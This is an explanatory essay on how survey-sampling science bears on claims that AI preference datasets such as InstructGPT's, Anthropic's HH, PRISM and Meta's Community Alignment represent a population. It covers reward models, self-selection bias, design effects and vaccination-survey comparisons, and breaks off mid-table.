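# What survey science implies for claims that preference data represents a population

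## What it means for preference data to represent a population

Preference data records which of two or more responses from an AI model a person preferred. Developers use it to train language models, the systems behind chatbots, and to compare models. The people who make the choices are called annotators, whether they are paid workers, survey respondents or volunteers, and all the annotators behind one dataset form its annotator pool. Some developers and researchers present the results as the preferences of a country's public, or of humanity. This is a population claim, a statement that what holds in the annotator pool also holds in a larger group. Survey methodologists, who study how to learn about a population by questioning part of it, have debated since the 1890s when such claims are sound.

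### From choices to a trained model

Preference data became important because of a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference data and use it to train a reward model to predict which response people will choose. Finally, the language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the preference data.

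The usual reward model follows the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each response a score r and sets the probability that a person prefers response A to response B at

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose 60% of an annotator pool prefers answer A to answer B. The best-fitting score gap is ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41 in A's favour, and training pushes the language model towards answers like A. If only 40% of the public would prefer A, the right gap for that public is −0.41, and training pushes the model away from the kind of answer most of them prefer. The formula has no term for who made the choices, so any match between the pool and a public has to come from how developers recruited their annotators.

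To train InstructGPT, an early and influential case, OpenAI hired 40 contractors based on a screening test and had them rank model outputs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) wrote that the result matched the stated preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", and they did not claim that it matched human values at large. They also showed outputs to contractors who had supplied no training data, and these contractors preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had. This is decent evidence that the preferences carry over to other contractors but weak evidence about anyone else, and Ouyang's team asked for more work on broader groups of users.

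RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. According to the November 2026 version of Lambert's book, developers combine it with training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and the preference step mostly governs style and other qualities that are hard to specify. People can differ on these qualities without anyone being wrong, so it matters whose choices the data records.

### What a random draw buys

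A population claim needs a target population, the defined group that the claim is about, such as adults living in France. To sample that group, researchers need a sampling frame, which is a list or its equivalent from which to pick people. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), in *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), defines a probability sample as one that researchers select from a known frame, with a known, non-zero chance for each potential participant. An opt-in sample consists of people who chose to join a panel, platform or study, and nobody knows how likely each of them was to be included.

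The standard example of an unrepresentative sample is the *Literary Digest* poll of 1936. *Representation*, part of Matthew Salganik's social research textbook *Bit by Bit*, describes how the magazine mailed ballots to 10 million Americans, mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The ballots pointed to a win for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. Telephone and car owners were richer than other voters and leaned towards Landon, and Landon's supporters were also more likely to reply. Researchers still disagree about which problem caused the wrong prediction. *Sample representation in the social sciences* (Zhao, 2020) cites a 1976 study that attributed it to missing replies rather than to the lists. The magazine had tried to contact everyone on its lists, so by the usual definition it had no sampling error.

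A made-up town shows what a random draw would have changed. Of its 10,000 adults, 6,000 prefer blunt answers from a chatbot and 4,000 prefer gentle ones. The reason may be age, occupation, temperament or something no researcher has thought of. A researcher draws 1,000 of the names at random, so everyone has a one-in-ten chance of being picked. On average, the sample will contain 600 people who prefer blunt answers, and in about 95 draws out of 100 it will contain between 571 and 629. The researcher doesn't need to know what drives the preference, because nothing about a person affects their chance of being drawn.

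Now suppose the researcher advertises online instead, and a quarter of the blunt camp signs up but only an eighth of the gentle camp does. The pool has 2,000 people, twice as many as before, and 75% of them prefer blunt answers. A bigger campaign that drew people at the same relative rates would give 75% again. This error is called selection bias, and it arises because the people who take part differ from those who don't in what is being measured. To correct it, the researcher has to find out what made people join and how that relates to what they prefer. The researcher didn't need to know this when drawing from the drum.

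In a 1934 passage that Zhao quotes, the statistician Jerzy Neyman calls a sampling method representative if the intervals it yields miss the true value no more often than a rate fixed in advance, "whatever the unknown properties of the population". People's chances of being sampled need not be equal. If each woman in the town has a one-in-five chance and each man a one-in-ten chance, the researcher can correct the estimate by counting each sampled man twice.

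Random selection still has limits. Its guarantee covers the method over many draws, so any single sample can be unrepresentative by chance, and in practice people refuse to take part. The US National Comorbidity Survey, a large random sample, was 47.5% male when the country was 49.1% male, and its researchers adjusted for the gap. Zhao concludes that social scientists should judge a sample by its balance on the features that matter, however they drew it. But that requires knowing which features matter, which was Neyman's complaint about hand-picked samples. Zhao's examples show little agreement on this. The American survey adjusted for seven traits, a similar German one for four, and an Australian one for none.

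### Five readings of one sentence

The word "representative" obscures these distinctions. The statisticians William Kruskal and Frederick Mosteller catalogued its meanings in four papers published in 1979 and 1980. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) applied the catalogue to AI datasets and found that researchers often use the word without specifying what they mean. An example of such use would be "Our 1,000 annotators are representative of adults living in France."

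To say that preference data represents a population may mean that the pool of annotators is a miniature of the country. If one adult in five lives in the Paris region, so do about 200 of 1,000 annotators. Anyone can check this for traits that a census counts, but the match does not extend to other traits. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, point out that a perfect miniature is impossible because it would have to match on every variable and combination of variables. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses "represent" in this sense. Its developers replace a convenient pool with panels or weights that satisfy demographic quotas, and they concede that quotas are imperfect proxies for values.

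Representation may also mean coverage, which requires every group to have someone in the pool, in whatever proportion. A pool in which half the annotators come from Corsica meets this standard if every other region is present. Such an imbalance can be good practice in machine learning. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) contrast survey researchers, who want groups at their true frequency, with developers, who often oversample rare groups so that a model learns to handle them.

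A third reader takes the sentence to mean that the annotators are typical French people, but someone has to decide what is typical. Chasalow and Levy give the example of *Middletown*, Helen and Robert Lynd's 1929 study of Muncie, Indiana. The Lynds wanted a town as representative as possible of American life, chose one with few Black and foreign-born residents, and left the Black residents out of their results. Reviewers read the book as a description of the nation.

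Under Neyman's definition, the sentence means that developers can calculate from these 1,000 people what French adults would choose, and how far off the figure may be. The Corsican pool could qualify if the developers drew it at random within each region and weighted the answers accordingly. A claim about a population needs this sense of the word, and the other senses are not enough. For example, a miniature that matches French adults by region and age can still consist entirely of people who enjoy testing chatbots.

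Finally, calling data representative may be a form of praise. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard found a dataset from 2021 whose makers called it representative of all possible information of its kind because it came from large Wikipedia passages. The word "representative" lends authority, as George Gallup understood when he advertised his opinion polls in the 1930s and 1940s as scientific and democratic. Chasalow and Levy advise using the word sparingly, since it "can rarely stand alone".

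### Who answers, and what the answer records

A flawless random sample still gives a bad estimate if the question is bad. Survey researchers keep track of errors in both the sample and the questions with a framework called total survey error, which *Total survey error* by Groves and Lyberg (2010) describes as the central organising structure of their field. The framework separates measurement from representation. Bit by Bit's *The total survey error framework* gives the example of a researcher studying attitudes to online privacy in France, who must first infer each respondent's attitude from their answers (measurement) and then infer the country's attitudes from the respondents' (representation). Errors in either step may be random, varying from one repetition of the survey to the next, or systematic, persisting across repetitions.

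Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, applied the framework to annotation. Annotating is much like filling in a web survey, and both need accurate answers from the right range of people. The table below follows the mapping in Eckman and colleagues' later course and adds two errors, nonresponse and processing, from the version of the framework in *TED-On* (2019), a paper on data from online platforms. The examples are illustrative.

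| Branch | Error | In a survey | In preference data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representation | Coverage | The frame omits some adults | Some groups have no members on the annotation platform |
| Representation | Sampling | The people drawn differ from the frame | The annotators hired differ from the platform's members |
| Representation | Nonresponse | People refuse to answer | Invited annotators ignore the task or quit |
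| Measurement | Validity | The question misses the attitude | Annotators reward length when developers want helpfulness |
| Measurement | Response | An interviewer sways the answer, or the respondent rushes | An annotator misreads, tires or follows a personal habit |
| Measurement | Processing | Staff miscode a written answer | Developers discard ties or keep only the majority's choice |

Representation errors bias preference data when people's reasons for taking part also influence their choices. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter give the example of a keen cyclist annoyed by cars in bike lanes, who may be more likely both to sign up to label photographs of possible violations and to see violations in them.

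A model that learns from a skewed pool of labelers learns the skew, so the comparison with polling holds even though pollsters estimate proportions and developers want a model that predicts labels for new cases. Eckman and colleagues acknowledge this difference. They argue that it is more important for the whole dataset to reflect the public's views than for the labels on each item to do so. According to the later course, each item usually gets about three labels, which is too few to represent a country.

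The measurement branch carries over less smoothly, because annotators play two different roles. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, write the label that annotator i gives to item j on occasion t as

Y_ijt = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt,

where μ_j is the item's true label, β_j the error due to the item's difficulty, ρ_i the annotator's stable tendencies and σ_ijt the noise of the moment. In this version every lasting difference between annotators is error. That suits a question with one right answer, such as whether a claim is true. For subjective tasks Chew and colleagues extend the model so that the true label may differ from one annotator to the next. A population claim about preferences needs the extended version, since the differences between people are what it sets out to describe.

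American crop statistics went through the same change a century ago. According to Chasalow and Levy, the Department of Agriculture long relied on volunteers, valued for their good judgement, to estimate local harvests. In the 1920s it began asking farmers to report only on their own farms, so it began to matter whether those farmers resembled the rest. Contractors who pass a screening test and apply a developer's guidelines are closer to the volunteers. Their skill makes them better judges of quality but less like the public.

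### People and prompts

A poll asks everyone the same few questions, and its readers can see them. Preference data depends on a sample of prompts and candidate responses as well as a sample of annotators. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took prompts mainly from customers who tried earlier versions of the model on OpenAI's website, capped them at 200 per user, and added some that the contractors wrote themselves. The prompts were mostly in English, and the candidate responses came from OpenAI's own models. These are not random samples of the questions people want to ask a chatbot or the answers a chatbot might give.

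Changing the sample of prompts can reverse a result even when the sample of annotators stays the same. Suppose 70% of French adults prefer the terser of two responses when they ask a factual question, but only 30% prefer it when they ask for personal advice. In a dataset with 80% factual prompts and 20% advice prompts, the terser response wins 62% of comparisons (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). With 20% factual prompts and 80% advice prompts, it wins 38%. The annotators could be a perfect probability sample of French adults in both cases. When annotators write their own prompts, the two samples also depend on each other, because changing who takes part changes what they ask.

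AAPOR requires its members to define the population under study and to generalise only as far as their sampling frames and methods allow. For preference data, that means defining both a population of people and a population of prompts. Eckman and colleagues leave open whether the relevant people are those who use a model or those it affects. A claim precise enough to test might be that adults living in France would prefer model A's responses to model B's on most of the prompts that French users sent in March 2026. A dataset could represent those adults but not those prompts, or the reverse.

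## Who supplies preference data and how many people it holds

The best-known early preference datasets came from small teams of paid contractors. Developers and researchers have since turned to online research platforms, labelling companies, public consultations and the votes of chatbot users. These pools range from a few dozen people to thousands. Claims about whom the data represents also vary, and the strongest claims don't always come from those with the largest pools.

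### Hired contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. Ouyang and colleagues chose people who were good at spotting sensitive prompts and whose labels agreed with the researchers' own. They kept the group small so they could stay in close contact with the contractors, who worked full-time. Most of the contractors spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. To save money, the researchers usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, although contractors who judged the same comparison agreed only about 73% of the time.

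Ouyang and colleagues wrote that this group was "clearly not representative of the full spectrum of people" who would use the models or be affected by them. They also pointed out that the data reflected the preferences of researchers and customers as well as contractors. The researchers wrote the labelling instructions and settled difficult cases in a shared chat room. The customers, who supplied most of the prompts, came off a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. Agreement with the researchers was also a hiring criterion, so the contractors probably leaned towards OpenAI's judgements from the start.

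Anthropic's HH ("helpful and harmless") dataset is larger and came from a similar kind of pool. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, started with American workers who held the "master" qualification on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read samples of their conversations and kept working with those who wrote well and varied their topics, guessing that good writers would also judge responses well. These workers and further hires from Upwork formed a group of around 30 "select" workers who received tasks regularly.

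A second group of Mechanical Turk workers mostly did red-teaming, which means trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. In these conversations, the annotator picked the more harmful of two responses. About 44,000 of the paper's 162,000 comparisons are of this kind, and they don't record what annotators would want from a chatbot.

Anthropic gave its workers more freedom than OpenAI did to express their own views. Bai and colleagues let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant and did not screen them for agreement with the researchers, which was about 63%. The workers were still a narrow group. None of the 28 select workers who answered a demographic survey was over 54, and 82% of the 115 other workers who answered it were white. Bai and colleagues did not claim to represent a public, and expected their reward model to predict how often users would prefer one model to another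 "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

### A platform for paid studies

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, a website where people sign up for paid research. They recruited in November and December 2023 and paid £9 an hour. Participants first filled in a survey about their background and values. The researchers then asked each of them to hold six conversations with language models: two on any topic, two on something that reflected their values and two on something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave no guidelines on what made an answer good.

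The dataset's main population claim is that it includes "census-representative samples for two countries (UK, US)". Prolific filled these samples to match simplified census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues ordered 300 places in each country but ended up with 386 participants in the US and 341 in the UK. Cyberattacks had interrupted some participants, whose places went to other people with the same traits, but the interrupted participants then came back and finished.

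When Kirk and colleagues checked the samples against recent census data, the British one was fairly close, but the American one had too many white and middle-aged people. They removed participants with missing details or uneven sets of conversations and rebalanced the rest, which left 243 people in Britain and 230 in the United States. Some groups' shares of these smaller samples still differ from the census by up to about seven percentage points. Therefore, only 473 of the 1,500 participants belong to samples that are roughly census-representative, and only on three traits.

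For the rest of the world, Kirk and colleagues wanted a broad range of participants. They accepted only fluent English speakers who, according to Prolific's records, lived in the country where they were born. About 100,000 Prolific members qualified, and 70% of them were in Britain or the United States. All 6,584 who qualified in Africa lived in South Africa. To keep a few countries from dominating, the researchers ran separate studies for almost every country, capped each at 100 places and spread them across world regions.

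The PRISM paper's abstract describes "1,500 diverse participants from 75 countries". The 75 are countries of birth, and the participants lived in 38 countries. Twelve lived in France, 86 in South Africa and none in India or Nigeria. Of all participants, 59% had a university degree and 7% were 65 or older. The 530 participants in *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, also leaned towards young, white and highly educated people. PRISM is much more varied than the contractor datasets, but its international part consists of small groups of English speakers who all use the same website.

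### Two groups of people in Community Alignment

Meta's Community Alignment project collected choices from two groups, and readers can easily attribute the qualities of one to the other. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) first commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey 15,000 adults, with 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each respondent saw 20 prompts from a set of 60 and picked one of four responses to each. French respondents read in French and Brazilian respondents in Portuguese, while Indian respondents could choose Hindi or English.

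Zhang and colleagues call the YouGov samples "nationally representative", and a footnote explains that the samples match each country on age, gender, education and region, and in the United States also on race. "Representative" here means that the sample is a miniature of the population, matched on more traits than in PRISM. The survey was meant to compare the range of people's preferences with the range of models' responses.

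The dataset that Meta released for training models comes from different people, 3,603 annotators whom a labelling company hired in the same five countries and paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. In two waves during 2025, they made 233,319 comparisons, two thirds of them in languages other than English. They began with prompts that Meta supplied and later wrote their own.

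Meta set its targets for this pool to match the users of generative AI in each country, who in most places are younger than the adult population as a whole. The company missed these targets. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Annotators had to know some English to follow the instructions, which made it harder to find people with less schooling. Zhang and colleagues used the second wave to look for groups missing from the first. They then selected subsets totaling 2,215 people that come close to the targets on age, gender and ethnicity. They had hoped to balance education too but gave up, and about three quarters of the American subset had completed post-secondary education.

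The paper's abstract calls the dataset the "most representative" of its kind to date. In a footnote, the researchers say they avoid the word "representative" for the balanced subsets to distinguish them from the YouGov samples, and in an appendix they warn against treating a subset as fully representative. These statements are compatible, since a dataset can be more representative than others of its kind and still be far from representative of any population. But the abstract also mentions "representative samples from five countries (N=15,000)", and someone who reads only the abstract could take that for a description of the released data.

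PRISM's two national samples and Community Alignment's subsets are matched on the same three traits. Kirk and colleagues call the PRISM samples "census-representative", while Zhang and colleagues call the Community Alignment subsets "balanced".

### Public consultations and user votes

Some developers have asked members of the public how a model should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 American adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The organisers aimed for a sample that matched the country on age, gender, income and region. Participants wrote about 1,100 statements and cast about 38,000 votes, and Anthropic trained a model on a "constitution" based on the results. Participants voted on rules and did not compare responses, so their votes were not preference data in the usual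 sense. A person who votes for a rule may still dislike the responses it leads to.

OpenAI's collective alignment work of 2025 was closer to preference data. More than 1,000 people around the world ranked model responses, and OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Both companies spoke of "public input", which requires only that members of the public took part. Saying that the American public, or the world's, holds the resulting views would be a stronger claim.

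User votes involve no recruitment. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Kirk and colleagues describe the users behind this and similar datasets as narrow communities, whose prompts lean towards coding and other practical tasks. These datasets also lack the demographic details needed to compare the voters with a census.

When Kirk and colleagues applied the same ranking method to PRISM and Chatbot Arena, OpenAI's GPT models did significantly worse in PRISM, and some open models, such as zephyr-7b, did significantly better. The gap may come from differences between the participants, from PRISM's more controversial topics or from PRISM paying its participants. The comparison can't separate these causes, but it shows that a large number of votes isn't enough to establish which model people in general prefer.

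### Comparisons are not people

Dataset developers often advertise the number of comparisons they collected, which can be thousands of times the number of annotators. But one person's choices tend to be similar. Someone who dislikes long answers will probably keep disliking them, so their thousandth choice adds less information about the public than a new person's first choice.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, the factor by which repeated judgments from the same people inflate the variance of an estimate. Suppose that n annotators each make m judgments, and that we record whether they chose the longer response. Each judgment has variance s², and any two judgments by the same person have correlation r. The variance of one person's total is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

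ms² + m(m − 1)rs².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of that person's average. Dividing again by n gives the variance of the average across all annotators:

(s² / nm) × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If every judgment came from a different person, the variance would be s²/(nm). The design effect is therefore 1 + (m − 1)r. Dividing the number of comparisons by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent comparisons that would give an equally precise estimate.

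With an illustrative r of 0.05, if half of all choices favour the longer response, individuals' rates of choosing it have a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. HH has 169,352 comparisons, and Zhang and colleagues list it with 115 annotators. With equal workloads, each annotator would have made about 1,473 comparisons. The design effect would then be about 74.6, and the whole dataset would give about the same precision as 2,270 independent comparisons. The table applies the same calculation to the other pools.

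| Pool | People | Comparisons or choices | Average per person | Effective sample size (variance only) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HH | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 | 2,270 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 | 14,600 |
| Community Alignment dataset | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 | 55,700 |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | 300,000 | 20 | 153,800 |

PRISM has less than a sixth as many comparisons as HH, but its effective sample size is over six times as large. More comparisons from the same annotators would hardly have helped HH, because as the number of comparisons per annotator, m, grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of n/r, which is 2,300 for 115 people.

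The numbers of people are uncertain. Only 1,396 of PRISM's participants held any conversations, which lowers its effective sample size to about 14,100. The figure of 115 for HH includes only the general workers who answered Anthropic's demographic survey. Kirk and colleagues instead list 28 participants, the select workers who answered, which would make HH's effective sample size about 560. Neither figure includes everyone who contributed.

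Unequal workloads reduce the effective sample size further. In the formula, m then becomes the sum of the squared workloads divided by the total number of comparisons. Suppose 20 of HH's 115 people made 80% of the comparisons, in line with Bai and colleagues' description of their early data, and workloads were equal among those 20 and among the other 95. The effective sample size then falls from 2,270 to about 615.

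Rankings also produce repeated data from the same person. InstructGPT's contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons from one person on one prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that these comparisons were so closely correlated that shuffling them together as separate data points made the reward model overfit after a single pass. They solved this by processing all the comparisons from a prompt together, which helps training but doesn't increase the number of people in the data.

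The design effect matters most for estimates of what a public prefers. A developer can still learn a lot from an annotator's later comparisons, because they cover new prompts and responses. The effective sample sizes above account for variance but not bias. With 14,600 independent comparisons, the standard error on a 50% share is about 0.4 percentage points. But if Prolific's members choose longer answers ten points more often than the public does, an estimate of how often the public chooses them will still be about ten points too high.

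Kirk and colleagues tested how much the number of people matters. They drew 100 PRISM participants at random, ranked the 21 models by their ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. The top ten models' scores varied so much between draws that the order among them was unclear. In another experiment, they drew random groups from the British and American samples, found the model each group rated highest on average, and checked how the wider sample had rated it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that other people liked less.

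A claim about one country depends on the participants from that country. PRISM includes 12 adults living in France, and the Community Alignment dataset includes 505, of whom 225 are in the balanced subset. The YouGov survey includes 3,000.

Claims about a single prompt rest on even fewer people. HH and PRISM have one annotator per prompt. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten annotators, which is unusual and useful for studying disagreement. But if ten people split evenly between two responses, the standard error on that 50% share is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 10), or about 16 percentage points. Reducing it to five points would take 100 independent annotators per prompt.

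## How self-selection biases an opt-in pool

Suppose half of a country's adults prefer cautious answers from a chatbot and the other half prefer bold ones. Of those who prefer caution, 3 in every 10,000 join an annotator pool, compared with 2 in every 10,000 of the rest. Then 60% of the annotators will prefer cautious answers, although only 50% of the country's adults do. Recruiting more people would not change the result if the two groups kept joining at the same 3-to-2 ratio.

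This kind of error can also reverse a majority. With the same difference in joining rates, if 41% of the public prefer caution, 51% of the pool will.

### Three sources of error

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, showed that the difference between a sample's average answer and the population's is always the product of three terms:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ.

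The first term, ρ, is the correlation across the population between joining the sample and giving a particular answer. Meng calls it the data defect correlation. It is positive if people who prefer caution are more likely to join, negative if they are less likely to, and zero if joining is unrelated to the answer. The second term depends on f, the fraction of the population in the sample. It is large when f is small and reaches zero when everyone takes part. The third term, σ, is the standard deviation of the answer in the population. For a question with two options, it peaks at 0.5 when people split evenly and is zero when everyone agrees, since any sample would then give the right result.

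The formula follows from a few lines of algebra. Let R be 1 for each person who joined and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for people who prefer caution and 0 for the rest. Multiplying G by R removes everyone who stayed out, so the pool's average answer is the population average of R × G divided by the population average of R. Subtracting the population average of G gives

error = (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / average of R.

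The numerator is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation ρ times their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. The denominator is f, and dividing √(f(1 − f)) by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). The formula holds for both random samples and volunteers, because it doesn't depend on how people came to join, but it assumes that the recorded answers are true.

Suppose 1,500 annotators come from a population of 250 million adults who split evenly between caution and boldness. The fraction f is 0.000006, which makes the second term about 408. If ρ is 0.0005, the error is 0.0005 × 408 × 0.5, or about 10 percentage points.

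A correlation of 0.0005 is tiny mainly because almost nobody joins. It still means that about 7.2 in every million people who prefer caution became annotators, compared with 4.8 in every million of the others, a ratio of 1.5, as in the opening example. Under simple random sampling, the typical size of the correlation ρ is 1/√(N − 1), where N is the population size. For 250 million adults that is about 0.00006, an eighth of the correlation in the example.

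### What more volunteers change

Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size that counts bias as well as variance. It is the size of the simple random sample that would have the same expected squared error, and for a large population it is approximately

n_eff = (f/(1 − f)) × (1/ρ²).

The pool of 1,500 annotators has an error of about 10 points, the same as the standard error of a random sample of 24 people on an even split.

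Accounting for bias similarly reduces PRISM's effective sample size, which was about 14,600 when only variance was counted. On a question where its participants differ from the public by ten percentage points, PRISM estimates the public's answer about as accurately as a random sample of 25 people would.

Recruiting more people doesn't reduce the error when the new recruits join at the same relative rates as the old ones. The second term of Meng's formula shrinks as the pool grows, which would reduce the error if ρ stayed the same, but ρ grows just as fast. Going from 1,500 annotators to 150,000 divides the second term by about ten and multiplies ρ by about ten, so the pool still shows 60%.

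A larger pool does shrink the reported uncertainty. If each annotator answers once, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 57.5% to 62.5% with 1,500 annotators and from 59.8% to 60.2% with 150,000. Neither interval includes the true value of 50%, and the larger pool makes the wrong answer look more certain. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." With only 50 annotators, the interval would run from about 46% to 74%, which does include the true value.

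Meng's main example is the 2016 US presidential election, in which Donald Trump's supporters were slightly less likely than other voters to report their plans to pollsters. Meng estimated the correlation ρ at about −0.005, using a large election survey. By a rough guess, the polls in the final weeks reached up to 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people. With that correlation, their combined answers were only as accurate as a random sample of about 400 people.

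Meng could estimate ρ because the election revealed the true vote shares. The pool alone isn't enough to estimate ρ, because it contains nobody who stayed out. In their methods review, *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation*, Kawano, Vedensky and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that estimating ρ takes outside information or modelling assumptions. The best evidence on self-selection therefore comes from questions with known answers.

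### Counting vaccinations

Covid-19 vaccination was such a question, because health authorities counted the doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared figures from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) with three online surveys that had asked American adults whether they had received a first dose.

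| Survey | Responses | Share of invited people who took part | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 a week | 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a wave | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios-Ipsos | 1,000 a wave | 50% | 4 points |

The smallest survey came closest to the CDC figure, and its 95% confidence intervals included that figure in 10 of 11 waves. The Facebook survey's intervals were too narrow to see on a chart and missed by a wide margin. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April 2021 the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses were only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, counting both bias and variance. The official counts may also contain errors, but they showed uptake of about 62% by mid-May, so a 10% error in them would account for only about six of the 17 points.

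The surveys differed in whom they could reach and who replied. Ipsos recruited its panel by post from a random sample of addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home. The Census Bureau could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which it had an email address or mobile number, and Facebook could invite only its active users. The 50% participation rate for Axios-Ipsos counts only people who had already agreed to join the panel, so it overstates how willing the public was to take part.

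Both of the large vaccination surveys sent invitations at random within their lists, so neither was a pure opt-in sample. Self-selection came in when most people ignored the invitations. Annotation platforms usually don't invite people at random at any stage, because people find the site, create an account and choose their tasks. The surveys therefore show that bias can be large even with safeguards that most annotator pools lack, but they don't measure the bias in preferences about chatbots.

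Small samples can be biased too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. Random selection can also produce biased estimates when many people refuse to take part. In *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data*, Yang, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) studied the Indian version of the Facebook survey, which overestimated first-dose uptake by 37 points on average. A telephone survey with random selection and about a tenth as many respondents still overestimated it by 14 points.

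*Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* (von Glasenapp, 2025) compared 50 academic surveys in Germany with official vaccination records. Among adults under 60, the opt-in web surveys varied more than any other type, with some overestimating vaccination uptake and others underestimating it. But every telephone-only or web-only survey that used probability sampling also overestimated uptake in that age group. Probability surveys that combined two ways of responding, such as paper and web, were the most accurate, with a typical error of 4 percentage points.

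### Levels, changes and rankings

The Facebook survey's designers, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), objected in *Big data, big problems* to an earlier draft in which Bradley's team put the survey's effective sample size at 20. They agreed that the survey overestimated vaccination, but argued that no single number can describe a survey's fitness for every purpose. They had built theirs to detect local rises in Covid symptoms and to compare places.

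In one test, Reinhart and Tibshirani ranked the states by vaccination rate. They simulated random samples of different sizes to see how many people it would take to rank the states as accurately as the Facebook survey did. A random sample of 20 Americans wouldn't be enough, since most states would have nobody in it. In late March 2021, when the survey's ranking was close to its worst, it took nearly 4,000 people to match it. By summer it took between 15,000 and 20,000.

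Bradley and colleagues argue that bias can distort trends too. The Facebook survey's error grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May, so it exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. Yang and colleagues later found a way to reconcile much of the disagreement over trends. Counting bias as part of the error, they found that the American survey was typically as accurate as a random sample of 15 people for the overall vaccination rate, but as accurate as one of about 10,000 for the change from one week to the next.

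The opening example shows how both can be true. If support for caution rises from 50% to 52%, a pool with the same 1.5-to-1 joining rates goes from 60% to 61.9%. The pool overstates support by about ten points both times, so the measured change is nearly right. If support rises from 10% to 50%, the pool goes from 14.3% to 60%, and the measured change is almost six points too large. The pool's error grows from 4.3 to 10 points even though people's willingness to join hasn't changed. Bradley and colleagues offer this as one explanation for the surveys' growing errors.

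The same cancellation can make estimates of differences between groups more accurate. Yang and colleagues found that the Facebook survey put the gap in uptake between American women and men at 5 percentage points, while official data put it at 7. The survey's estimate of that gap was about as accurate as one from a random sample of 2,000 people, whereas its estimate of the overall rate, from the same respondents, was only as accurate as one from a random sample of 7 people.

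This supports a more limited use of preference data. A developer who asks the same kind of pool to judge successive versions of a model may learn whether people are becoming happier with its tone, even if the pool likes that tone more than the public does. This works only if the bias stays about the same, and a new recruitment campaign or a different pay rate could change it. The bias does not cancel out of an estimate of a level, such as the claim that 60% of a country's adults prefer the new version.

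### Pew's comparison of six samples

Surveys that did badly on vaccination might do better on other topics. The Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, tested a wider range. *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (Mercer and Lau, 2023) reports how 29,937 US adults answered the same questions in June and July 2021. They came from six samples of about 5,000 people each. Three samples were from panels that recruited members at random from postal addresses, and three were from opt-in suppliers.

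Mercer and Lau compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government surveys and records, on topics such as employment, health, housing and voting. They weighted all six samples the same way, and the opt-in suppliers also filled quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and education. For each benchmark, they averaged the size of the errors across the possible answers, regardless of whether the estimates were too high or too low.

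The average error was 5.8 percentage points for the opt-in samples and 2.6 for the probability-based panels. About half of the opt-in results were off by more than 5 points, compared with about one in ten of the results from the probability-based panels. The subgroup figures below use the 25 benchmarks available for each group.

| Group | Average error, probability-based panels | Average error, opt-in samples |
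|---|---:|---:|
| Ages 18–29 | 3.6 points | 11.2 points |
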